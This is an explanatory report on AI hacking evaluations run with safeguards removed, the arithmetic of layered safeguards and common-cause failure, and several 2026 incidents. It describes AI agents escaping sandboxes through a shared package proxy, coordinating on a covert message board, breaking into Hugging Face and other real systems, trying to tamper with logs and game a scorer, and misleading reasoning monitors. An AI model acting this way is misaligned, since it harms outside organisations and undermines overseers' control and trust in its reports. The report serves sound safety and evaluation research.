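# Removing one AI safeguard because another is trusted: evaluations, containment and common-cause failure

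## What does it mean to remove one safeguard because another is trusted?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can do something harmful, such as breaking into computers. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic ran such tests on its Claude models with the usual misuse filters off, in an environment that the company and its contractor, Irregular, believed had no internet connection. The environment was connected to the internet, and in six runs the models got into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

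Anthropic had left the filters off on purpose. The testers wanted to know what the model could do, and if a filter blocks an attack, they can't see whether the model could have carried it out. Without the filters, the company was relying on containment to keep the test safe. It acknowledges that testing this way "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

Other testers do the same. Nine days earlier, OpenAI (2026), the maker of the GPT models, had similarly described running its own hacking tests without production filters, to estimate the most the models can do, and in a "highly isolated environment". The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models from several companies, wrote in its *Incident Report* that such settings "have been common practice in frontier AI evaluations".

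### The layers around a deployed model

A safeguard, or layer, is any measure meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a model. Developers classify safeguards differently, but most of those applied to a released model fall into six kinds.

- Refusal training makes the model itself decline harmful requests. It works by degrees. On OpenAI's own collection of hacking jailbreaks (requests worded to slip past a refusal), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 59%, by the figures in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Developers sometimes test a helpful-only model, which is a version without this training.
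- The system prompt is the standing text that a developer places ahead of each conversation to set out what the model may and may not do. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in this text improved the way its Mythos 5.1 model handled harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate filters that read a model's inputs or outputs and block those they judge dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, though some attacks still get past them.
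- Monitoring means watching a model's actions or reasoning, during a run or after it, with or without the power to stop it. OpenAI offers a version with that power in its coding product Codex, where a second model reviews any step that needs special permission before the step runs.
- Containment is the whole set of technical barriers that keep a model from reaching outside systems. It includes the sandbox, which is the isolated computer environment in which the model runs, and the controls on the network. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, warn that sandboxes have flaws that are hard to foresee, and that more capable models are better at finding them.
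- Human response is the work of the people who receive an alert, decide what it means and stop the run. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Developers do not rely on these safeguards equally. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes the model's own alignment (roughly, its trained disposition to behave as intended) as the main safeguard against misbehaviour, and monitoring as an additional layer. Containment is often loose for a released model, because an AI agent asked to repair a customer's website needs access to that website. A hacking test removes some of the safeguards closest to the model, so safety depends mostly on containment instead.

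### Defence in depth

Safety engineers call layering safeguards "defence in depth". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as using multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work. Its example is from public health, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail some of the time but together cut infections substantially.

Layered safeguards are usually described with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason made famous. Each layer is a slice with holes in it, and an accident happens only where the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) contrasts this model with an older hope in AI safety, that researchers would find one technique dependable enough to rely on alone. The paper argues that this hope is misplaced because no known technique comes close to the reliability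 that a catastrophic risk would call for, and every technique depends at some point on fallible people and hardware. The refusal figures above support this argument, since 91.5% is a large improvement on 59% but still means that the model fails to refuse about one jailbreak in twelve.

The case for layers is strong, but most of the safety that defence in depth promises comes from the layers being independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, says that "Independence is the resource that defence in depth spends." A developer can call its layers independent in a policy document, but whether they are depends on how they fail. It takes some arithmetic to see how much difference this makes.

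### What independence means, in numbers

Call an occasion on which a safeguard is needed a demand. An attempt by a model to get past containment is a demand, and so is a harmful request from a user. Suppose two layers, A and B, face the same demands, and harm follows only if both fail. The probability of that is

P(A and B fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails given that A failed).

This equation always holds. In the special case of statistical independence, A's failure does not change the probability that B fails, so the last term is just P(B fails) and the equation multiplies the two separate failure rates.

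Suppose two layers, A and B, each fail once in 100 demands. Out of 10,000 demands, A lets 100 through, and the protection B adds depends on how many of those 100 it stops. If the layers fail independently, B stops 99 of them on average, so both layers fail together once in 10,000 demands. If they always fail together, B stops none, so both fail once in 100 demands and B adds nothing.

| How often B fails when A has failed | Demands out of 10,000 that get past both |
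|---|---|
| 1 time in 100 (independent) | 1 |
| 1 time in 10 | 10 |
| 1 time in 2 | 50 |
| Every time | 100 |

In the second row, B still stops 90 of the 100 demands that A missed, but the pair fails ten times as often as it would if A and B failed independently. For scale, Anthropic went back through 141,006 test runs in its review. If every run made one demand, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would mean about 14 bad runs in a set of that size, and a rate of one in 100 would mean about 1,400.

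More layers widen the gap. If the layers are independent, the chance that an attack succeeds is the product of their miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this rule and complains that people recommend layers without working out how much each contributes. Dung and Mai give the extreme example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If they are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion, far less often than a single technique that fails once in 100. If their failures coincide perfectly, all ten fail together one time in ten, which is ten times as often as the single technique.

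Real layers presumably fall somewhere between these extremes, but ordinary testing does not show where. A developer who tests A and B separately learns only their individual failure rates. If each fails on one demand in 100, the rate at which both fail together could be anywhere from zero, if B catches everything A misses, to one in 100. Narrowing that range requires checking how B performs on the demands that A has failed, and if A works well, there will be few of them.

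Two layers can look different and still fail for the same reason. A classifier and a sandbox serve different purposes and probably share no code, but one administrator who misunderstands the network could misconfigure both. Engineers call the failure of two or more redundant parts from one shared cause a common-cause failure, and they have models for estimating it. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven general ways such techniques can fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these failure modes. Their analysis is theoretical and mostly covers methods of training models, so it gives a reason to suspect that the layers of an evaluation could fail together, but no estimate of how likely that is.

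### A missing layer and a shared weakness

A test with reduced safeguards raises two easily confused questions: how much protection the tester removes by switching off a safeguard, and whether the remaining safeguards share a weakness.

If a filter and a sandbox each miss one dangerous attempt in 100, and their failures are independent, one attempt in 10,000 gets past both. (The figures are invented; nobody has published such rates for a real evaluation in this form.) With the filter off, every attempt reaches the sandbox and one in 100 gets through. The tester could have calculated this hundredfold loss of protection beforehand.

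In general, removing layer A multiplies the chance of harm by 1 ÷ P(A would have failed given that B failed). The more the two layers tended to fail on the same attempts, the smaller this increase is. If the filter and the sandbox had always failed on the same attempts, switching off the filter would add no risk, because the filter never caught anything that the sandbox let through. A tester who finds that removing a layer adds little risk may therefore have found that the two layers together gave less protection than expected.

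OpenAI has measured roughly how much a missing safeguard layer matters. After its models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, the company compared the plain system prompts it uses in research with the system prompt and surrounding software of its Codex product. In preliminary experiments, the product setup reduced the models' tendency to attack computers outside their task by more than 99%. That is a large effect for a layer that consists partly of written instructions. But the experiments measured what the models attempted, so they don't show how many of the remaining attempts a sandbox would have stopped.

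Now suppose that the filter is off, and that the sandbox and a monitor remain, each with a miss rate of one in 100. Their combined miss rate is one in 10,000, the same as before, only if they fail independently. If the monitor gets its data through the same gateway that enforces the sandbox's network rules, a model that takes over the gateway can both leave the sandbox and keep the monitor from detecting it. The combined miss rate is then closer to one in 100. A list of which safeguards were on and which were off would not show that the two depend on the same gateway.

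A filter that is off fails on every demand, whatever the sandbox does. The two failures are therefore independent by the definition above, and the missing filter is not itself a common-cause failure. Switching the filter off removes one factor from the product of the layers' failure probabilities, whereas a shared weakness would make it wrong to multiply those probabilities in the first place.

In the incidents of 2026, some safeguards were missing by choice and others through error. OpenAI had removed its classifiers, and then its containment failed because of a previously unknown software flaw. AISI had switched off the classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access, so the agents in its test that acted against real people online had not escaped from the sandbox. Anthropic had chosen to run without its classifiers and usual monitoring, but its network was open by mistake. The models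 still had their safety training, but the prompt assured them that they had no internet access, and on that false premise they mostly treated real companies as part of the exercise. The same misunderstanding had left the network open and led to the false statement in the prompt. That looks like a weakness shared by containment and the model's own judgement, two layers that few people would have thought to connect.

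Both companies have since argued that the safeguards on their released products would have stopped what happened. Anthropic states this without qualification, while OpenAI bases its claim on retrospective tests. They may well be right, but that would only show that removing those safeguards mattered, and would give no further reason to trust the ones they kept.

The two questions are also linked by the reason for the removal. A tester takes the filter off because they believe containment will hold. The same team, relying on the same picture of the network, may also configure the sandbox, write the prompt and decide which alerts matter. If that picture is wrong, the filter is missing exactly when it is needed, and other layers may be wrong in the same way.

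Testers have responded mainly by adding and tightening safeguards. OpenAI now writes that security controls must be "independent of one another" and is building separate network barriers for the sandbox and the computer cluster. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests, then tightened internet access and added real-time monitoring, and could resume most of its evaluation work by October 2026. The value of these additions depends on two questions that counting safeguards cannot answer: whether removing one safeguard because another is trusted makes safeguards depend on one another in ways evaluators do not see, and under what conditions several safeguards each provide separate protection.

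## Why do evaluators switch safeguards off, and which ones have to go?

Testers usually score a hacking test by counting the tasks the model completes. If the model refuses a task or a filter blocks its answer, the task counts as a failure, just as if the model lacked the skill. The score then understates what an attacker could get from the model after getting past its safeguards. Elicitation means closing that gap by getting the model to show the most it can do in a test.

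Some invented figures show how wide the gap could be. Suppose a model has the skill to solve 60 tasks out of 100, and its safeguards stop nine attempts in ten. If testers give it one attempt at each task, it solves about six. But an attacker can reword a request and try again. If each try has an independent one-in-ten chance of getting through, at least one of ten tries at a task gets through 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), which gives the attacker about 39 of the 60 tasks. Thirty tries would give about 57. Real attempts are probably less independent, since a filter that catches one wording will often catch a similar one, but six is still a poor guide to what a patient attacker can get.

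Evaluators also switch safeguards off because developers use these tests partly to decide which safeguards a model needs, and a low score obtained behind a filter cannot show that the filter is unnecessary. OpenAI says it runs ExploitGym to help decide this. Its models were taking that test when they broke out in July 2026. ExploitGym has 898 tasks built from real software vulnerabilities, and in each the model must turn a reported vulnerability into a working attack. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), describes the test and what followed.

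Filters would almost certainly spoil a test like this. OpenAI checked its production classifiers against high-risk answers from ExploitGym and found that the classifiers would have flagged the answers as unsafe. Willison recounts that the same kind of filter blocked Hugging Face staff when they tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, because the logs they submitted were full of real attack commands. Willison also could not get Claude Fable 5 to proofread his article about the affair.

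How much a filter lowers a real model's score is much less clear. The direct way to find out is to run one model on the same tasks with the filter on and with it off, but the accounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published of their 2026 incidents contain no such pair of scores. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction in attacks on outside computers under its product setup comes closest, but it measures the models' behavior, not their skill. The case for removal therefore rests on how the scoring works. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show whether a filter makes a model fail five more tasks in a hundred or fifty more.

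### What the policies ask for

Developers' safety policies commonly include the aim of full elicitation, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In METR's summary, developers intend to test in a way that does not underestimate what a model can do. OpenAI's policy on severe harm, the *Preparedness Framework*, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

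An evaluation's result can affect which safeguards a model needs before release. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its existing level of protection if the model's capabilities were far enough below a set threshold, but had to put stronger safeguards in place first if the model had passed it. A model that refused the test's tasks could have scored too low and been released without the stronger safeguards it needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, makes risk reports with external review central, and an understated score would presumably mislead outside reviewers too.

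OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, prioritizes different safeguards at each stage of a model's life: sandboxes during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse at release. Under this scheme, the misuse filter is mainly for the finished product, so a research test without one is consistent with the rules. Developers let AISI switch off their filters because they treat it as a trusted testing partner.

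The aim of full elicitation is no reason to leave a model unobserved, and recent policy has moved towards more observation. In August 2026 OpenAI decided that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking skill in its upcoming model, Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced monitoring for every use of Astra as an agent, including evaluations. OpenAI evidently does not think that monitoring spoils a test, and neither does the Australian Signals Directorate. The directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which gives guidance for tests with model-level safeguards "reduced or disabled", counts monitoring as part of the testing harness, the equipment with which testers run and control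 a test.

### What each organisation removed

Testing "without safeguards" can mean several different things. The three organisations whose tests went wrong in 2026 each removed a different set.

| Tester | Refusal training | Misuse classifiers | Instructions to the model | Monitoring | Internet access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reduced | Off | Generic research prompt | General security alerts | Packages only, through a proxy |
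| AISI | Kept | Off | No rule against acting on real people | General security alerts | Open on purpose |
| Anthropic | Kept | Off | No limits on where to search | Usual misuse monitoring off | Open by mistake |

Of these removals, only switching off the classifiers' power to block is clearly necessary, because a misuse classifier that blocks hacking would block the answers a hacking test is meant to measure. But testers could still let the classifier flag answers without blocking them. The same test would then show how many tasks the model can solve and how many of those solutions the classifier would have stopped. OpenAI did something similar after its incident. It ran the reviewing model from Codex over records of the runs and found in preliminary experiments that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried.

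Whether a test needs a helpful-only model depends on how often the ordinary model refuses. Anthropic kept the safety training in the tests that went wrong, and its models still attacked readily enough. Those tests were capture-the-flag exercises, which instructed the models to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Testers can count the open refusals in the records and switch to a helpful-only model if there are many.

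A model that gives up quietly is harder to interpret. In the ExploitGym results that Willison quotes, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120, but Claude Opus 4.7 solved fewer than the older Opus 4.6. The researchers who read Opus 4.7's runs saw that it often stopped early after judging that nobody could exploit the vulnerability. It may have judged wrongly, made little effort or been reluctant. The score does not distinguish these explanations, but comparing the model with a helpful-only version might.

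Removing refusal training for that comparison can also remove a protection for people outside the test. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real, and a helpful-only version might have continued. Sometimes testers don't have this protection to begin with. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety training.

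A hacking test probably does need its own system prompt, since a production prompt may forbid the acts that the test calls for, but the test prompt can still set limits. Anthropic set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden text, and now thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the model off the internet. AISI did not tell its agents to avoid manipulating real people, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. A rule about scope should not lower an honest solver's score, since a model that reaches the answer by a permitted route gets full credit, but nobody seems to have tested this.

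Removing the production prompt also affects risk differently from removing a filter, because the prompt makes harmful attempts rarer, while a filter is meant to stop them. Suppose that one run in 1,000 tried to attack outside computers under the product setup. At OpenAI's hundredfold ratio, about 100 in 1,000 would try it under a bare research prompt, and containment would have to stop them all. If containment missed one attempt in 100, there would be about one successful attack in every 1,000 runs instead of one in every 100,000. Prompts can greatly reduce the number of attempts that other layers have to stop, though the Australian Signals Directorate is right to warn against relying solely on them.

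### Blocking and recording

Testers who want an accurate measurement have less reason to switch off monitoring than any other safeguard. When a monitor copies every action to a log and sends alerts to staff, the model never receives the monitor's output. If nobody intervenes before the run ends, the model takes the same steps and gets the same score as it would without the monitor. A filter that blocks an answer, however, changes what happens next and so changes the score.

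Evaluators should remove a safeguard only if it blocks the acts that the evaluation is designed to score, as a misuse classifier usually does. The distinction between blocking and recording is not quite enough to decide what to remove, because a sandbox also blocks and evaluators keep it on. They can keep it because a well-designed sandbox blocks attacks on outside systems, which they don't want to measure. A log can also stay on because it blocks nothing.

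Even a monitor with the power to stop a run can pass this test. Suppose it halts any run in which the model attacks a computer outside the exercise. Runs that stay inside are unaffected, and the others are usually no longer useful as measurements. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, and a stolen answer does not show that a model could have built the exploit that ExploitGym required. Halting those runs would have made the results more accurate. If the monitor wrongly halts one legitimate run in 100, the score falls by about 1% of its value, but testers can find the halted runs in the log and repeat them.

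A monitor that only records is a weaker safeguard than the filter it might replace, because it prevents harm only if someone acts on the record in time. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the security alert on 28 July, but its agents had begun acting against real people on 25 July. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, and the company did not find them until late July.

### The cost of watching, and models that know they are watched

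Evaluators ran dangerous tests without monitoring them closely, even though monitoring doesn't affect the score. At OpenAI, this seems to have been a matter of priorities. The company had concentrated on its internal coding agents and frontier training runs, which it considered the highest risks. Its new rule requires monitoring in every evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.

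Monitoring everything is expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. The company already saves money by monitoring in stages. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power.

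A fifth more computing is a serious expense for a company that tests constantly. Testers with less to spend could read the records afterwards. Anthropic began its review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. But reading the records later cannot stop an attack, and the extra money mainly buys faster detection. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before its models breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate knowing about the incident and after expanding the system, so an unfamiliar attack may be harder to catch.

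One objection to the claim that recording leaves the score unchanged is that a model may behave differently if it believes someone is watching. It might deliberately do worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging, and monitoring would then lower that model's score without blocking anything. AI Lab Watch notes that OpenAI lists sandbagging among the research categories in its framework.

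But switching off the monitor would not make the model believe it was unobserved. In April 2026 AISI described putting an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who its human operator was, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such an agent can presumably also guess that someone will read its transcript. Testers worried about sandbagging would do better to hide the monitor from the model and compare scores with and without it on harmless tasks.

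Models may also try to alter the record of a test. An investigation of the OpenAI incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, found that agents tried to tamper with logs as part of a long effort to trick the scorer (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). According to OpenAI, none of the attempts it saw altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. It also found little sign that the models were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated graders. That is mildly reassuring about the models of 2026. The attempts are a reason to store logs where the model cannot reach them, but not a reason to stop logging.

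### Realism against isolation

Containment is meant to block only what lies outside the test, but it can also remove tools needed for the test. A human attacker downloads software, reads documentation and looks things up. A model without those resources may fail for reasons that would not hinder a real attacker, and its score would again be too low.

Evaluators have made this trade-off differently. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests are meant to have no internet connection. ExploitGym allowed connections to a short list of sites, from which the model could install standard software packages and the tools for building a browser component. OpenAI narrowed this access further by providing packages through a proxy inside its own network, but the model escaped through the proxy. AISI allowed access to the whole internet, later explaining that it wanted its agents to have the tools an attacker would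 have.

Making an evaluation more realistic does not always make it a better measurement, because the internet contains answers as well as tools. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in its internal tests. These made up 22% of the test, but 93% of the tasks that its agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside the package proxy. Models that could not solve a task honestly seem to have looked for ways to cheat, and wider internet access would have given them more places to look. Realistic details can also cause another problem. Anthropic notes that test networks commonly include them, so a model could not tell from a lifelike target alone that it had left the exercise.

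Many hacking tests can probably do without the open internet. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, and it now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default. OpenAI has since built offline environments for training and testing. But working offline means testers must predict which tools a model will need, and a missing tool can make the model seem less capable than it is. Testers can check for this by reading complete records of the failed runs.

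Elicitation also makes containment harder. OpenAI let some of its agents reason for far longer than its products allow, to find the upper limit of their skill. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to probe the sandbox and join the message board. The settings that measure skill most fully therefore also produce the most attempts to get out, when evaluators have already removed some of the safeguards that might have stopped them.

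AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admits it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Its mistake points to a difficulty with Anthropic's condition that the evaluation be "appropriately contained". The appropriate level of containment depends on how capable the model is, which the test is supposed to find out. Testers have to choose the containment first, usually using evidence from the previous model, and that evidence is least reliable when the new model is a large improvement.

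## What happened when evaluations with reduced safeguards reached real systems?

Between January and July 2026, AI models taking hacking tests acted against real companies and people. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off safeguards and relied on containment to keep the models inside their tests. AISI had given its agents internet access, so little except the models' training prevented them from acting against strangers online.

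### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It ran both without its production classifiers, its production system prompt or the second model that reviews risky actions in its products. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents fetched extra software through the package proxy, which OpenAI ran on a service called Artifactory.

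Many sandboxes shared this package service, which could also fetch things from the internet. The service was therefore part of what separated agents from each other and from the internet. Many workloads also used the same login, which was enough to let agents leave files on the service for other agents to read.

Agents began using both openings during training, two months before they broke into Hugging Face. On 8 May an agent working on a spreadsheet task needed online files it could not open. It tried to get them through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later another agent wrote a note on the service asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the service. An internal team saw some of this activity around then.

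| Date (2026) | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator control of the package service | Nothing yet |
| 27 June | A security tool flags scanning of the internal network | On-call staff trace it to the test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and staff discover the takeover | Takes the service offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
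| 6–7 July | The rebuilt service comes online | Restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems | Begins stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
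| 20–21 July | The two companies match their evidence | Blocks ExploitGym and discloses the incident |

Monitoring worked on 27 June, but the human response failed because the staff who followed up the alert let the run continue, even after working out that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route through the network. OpenAI does not explain the decision. Such decisions are hard during a hacking test because the tester expects to see attacks. When the service crashed a week later, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board, although on-call staff had already identified it.

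On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it knew about. It blocked the flaw behind the takeover, restricted what agents could ask of the service and removed the shared login from new workloads. After the repairs, many sandboxes depended on that one service. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents escaped to the internet again through another flaw in the same service. Nobody had known about this flaw, and the escape did not require the shared login.

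On 9 July, two agents separately broke out of their containers into the surrounding virtual machine. When one of them tried to reach the internet directly, the network controls blocked it. It then went through the package service, which those controls had to let sandboxes use. The service offered a way around both the container and the network controls, which an engineer could have counted as separate layers.

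Once outside, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also misused a storage account belonging to a user of another company and an application that a customer hosted with the cloud provider Modal.

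The alert of 19 July came from a separate attack. Agents in another test run had targeted OpenAI's own infrastructure, using material that earlier agents had left in the package service. These agents had already got through containment. Less than three hours after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI security monitoring tool that had raised it. OpenAI reports no tampering with the sensors.

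The leak in containment may also have weakened the research model's alignment. OpenAI trained that model while the message board and the route to the internet were open. Its later review found that the model increasingly probed systems outside its tasks as training went on, and that training sometimes rewarded this. OpenAI thinks learning to use improvised channels in training probably made the July message board a more obvious idea. If so, the same fault damaged both containment and the model's alignment, and the damage to alignment remained after engineers had fixed containment.

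### What outside investigators could establish

Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, and two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the new message board by 13 July, that these agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never took part, but more than 90% of the 533 that were active on the board while the attack was building joined it.

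Those 700 agents' failures were connected because the agents shared their discoveries. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them. The same agent later found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, another agent reproduced it for everyone, and hundreds then switched to the attack. If the agents had been isolated from one another, as OpenAI intended, each would have had to make these discoveries alone.

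Tasks with no honest solution triggered much of this. Nearly all the tasks discussed on the board were ones that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but only 22% of the tasks were unsolved. This may be because OpenAI counted a task as solved if any model had produced a correct answer, by any method.

The investigators found that most of the agents focused more on how the test's scorer worked than on finding solutions, although OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions online. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, around 60% were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and around 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The agents had already worked out how to generate the secret text that counted as an answer, but they did not submit it because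 they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked a real company partly to get past this check. Greenblatt and his co-investigators understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the text.

The models' training did little to restrain the agents. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the task, and one declined to take part for that reason. Between three and six of about 1,300 agents considered alerting a human, and none tried to. The attack slowed mainly because many agents, including its coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that an external process ended those runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

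OpenAI set the review's scope, which excluded how well the safeguards had worked, what happened in training and everything after 13 July. The company could also redact non-public information, and the investigators could not query the research model. These limits affect some findings more than others, but the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they come largely from a copy of the message board and from transcripts that the investigators estimate cover a little over 90% of the board's activity.

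The findings about motive are less certain. The transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. The model made errors that the investigators caught only later, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Agents had also faked some of the recorded outputs in about 7% of the transcripts, though every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test.

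### Anthropic, Irregular and an open connection

Anthropic's models already had internet access, so they did not have to break out of containment. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that six of 141,006 runs had affected three organisations. In September, it added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which brought the total to seven runs. The first search had relied on AI agents to find the relevant transcripts and had missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across that set while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

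Of 141,006 runs in which a model might have had internet access, six, or about one in 23,500, led to the model breaking into a real system. This rate doesn't measure how often containment failed, because containment was missing in every run with an open connection, whether or not the model noticed. Irregular, which built the tests, similarly puts the break-in rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

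Such a low rate makes the fault hard to find by reading transcripts. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 at random would have had about a 4% chance of picking any of the six. Trying to open an ordinary website from one of the affected machines would have revealed the open connection immediately.

The most damaging incident required both a naming mistake and an open network connection. A test cast the model as a malicious employee of a fictional company, and Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company's invented name matched a real domain. The contractor usually checks for such matches but missed this one because the domain was obscure. The instructions gave the internal addresses where the model should look, and in most runs it stayed there, but in a handful it went after the real domain. A working network barrier would have made the shared name harmless. The open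 connection was dangerous even without a shared name, since two of Anthropic's other models reached unrelated companies by different routes.

Irregular acknowledges that the incident involved several of its customers. Willison (2026) quotes an August post in which OpenAI describes an Irregular test that was accidentally connected to the internet. OpenAI says a model in that test attacked a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name. Anthropic and OpenAI run separate infrastructure, but their tests had the same flaw because both companies had hired Irregular.

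Irregular's account also helps explain why nobody saw the attacks as they happened. Existing monitoring tools flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test, so one attack on a real target is easy to miss among thousands of permitted attacks on simulated ones. The incidents usually happened late, after hundreds of steps. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of thousands of simulations.

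### How the models reacted to signs that a target was real

Anthropic had kept the models' safety training, so the incidents tested that training under poor conditions. The models were told in the prompt that they had no internet access, and they behaved differently as evidence built up that they did.

In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real, but continued the attack. It assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. When Anthropic replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

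Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. Early on it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation. Fifteen real systems installed the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security removed it. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

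The test environment shut down an internal research model's assigned target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 addresses for a replacement and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company.

In July Anthropic described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and was somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped. In September it withdrew much of that assessment. When researchers replayed the research model's run from the point where it had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

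That figure does not show what the model would have done over a longer run. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each block of ten actions, it would have stopped within 200 actions about 68% of the time (1 − 0.945²⁰). If its decisions were closely correlated, a model that carried on once would probably keep going, and its chance of stopping within 200 actions might stay near 5.5%. Anthropic does not know which is closer.

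The reassessment also weakens the explanation that the prompt had simply misled the models. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its run one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled new evidence as real after only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that the internet was real made it more likely to admit possible harm but barely changed what it did. It gave up its original plan only when a line in the evidence explicitly stated that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

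The prompt gave the models a false assurance, but their judgement also had a separate weakness that Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This bias can spread to another safeguard. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

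Giving the models a way to end their tasks might have prevented some of the harm. When researchers told the internal research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, it ended the task in every replay, within four steps of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after failing to find a way to abort its task, though Anthropic has studied that incident less closely.

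Written limits helped only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the task came immediately before its turn, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns came in between. The runs in these incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end.

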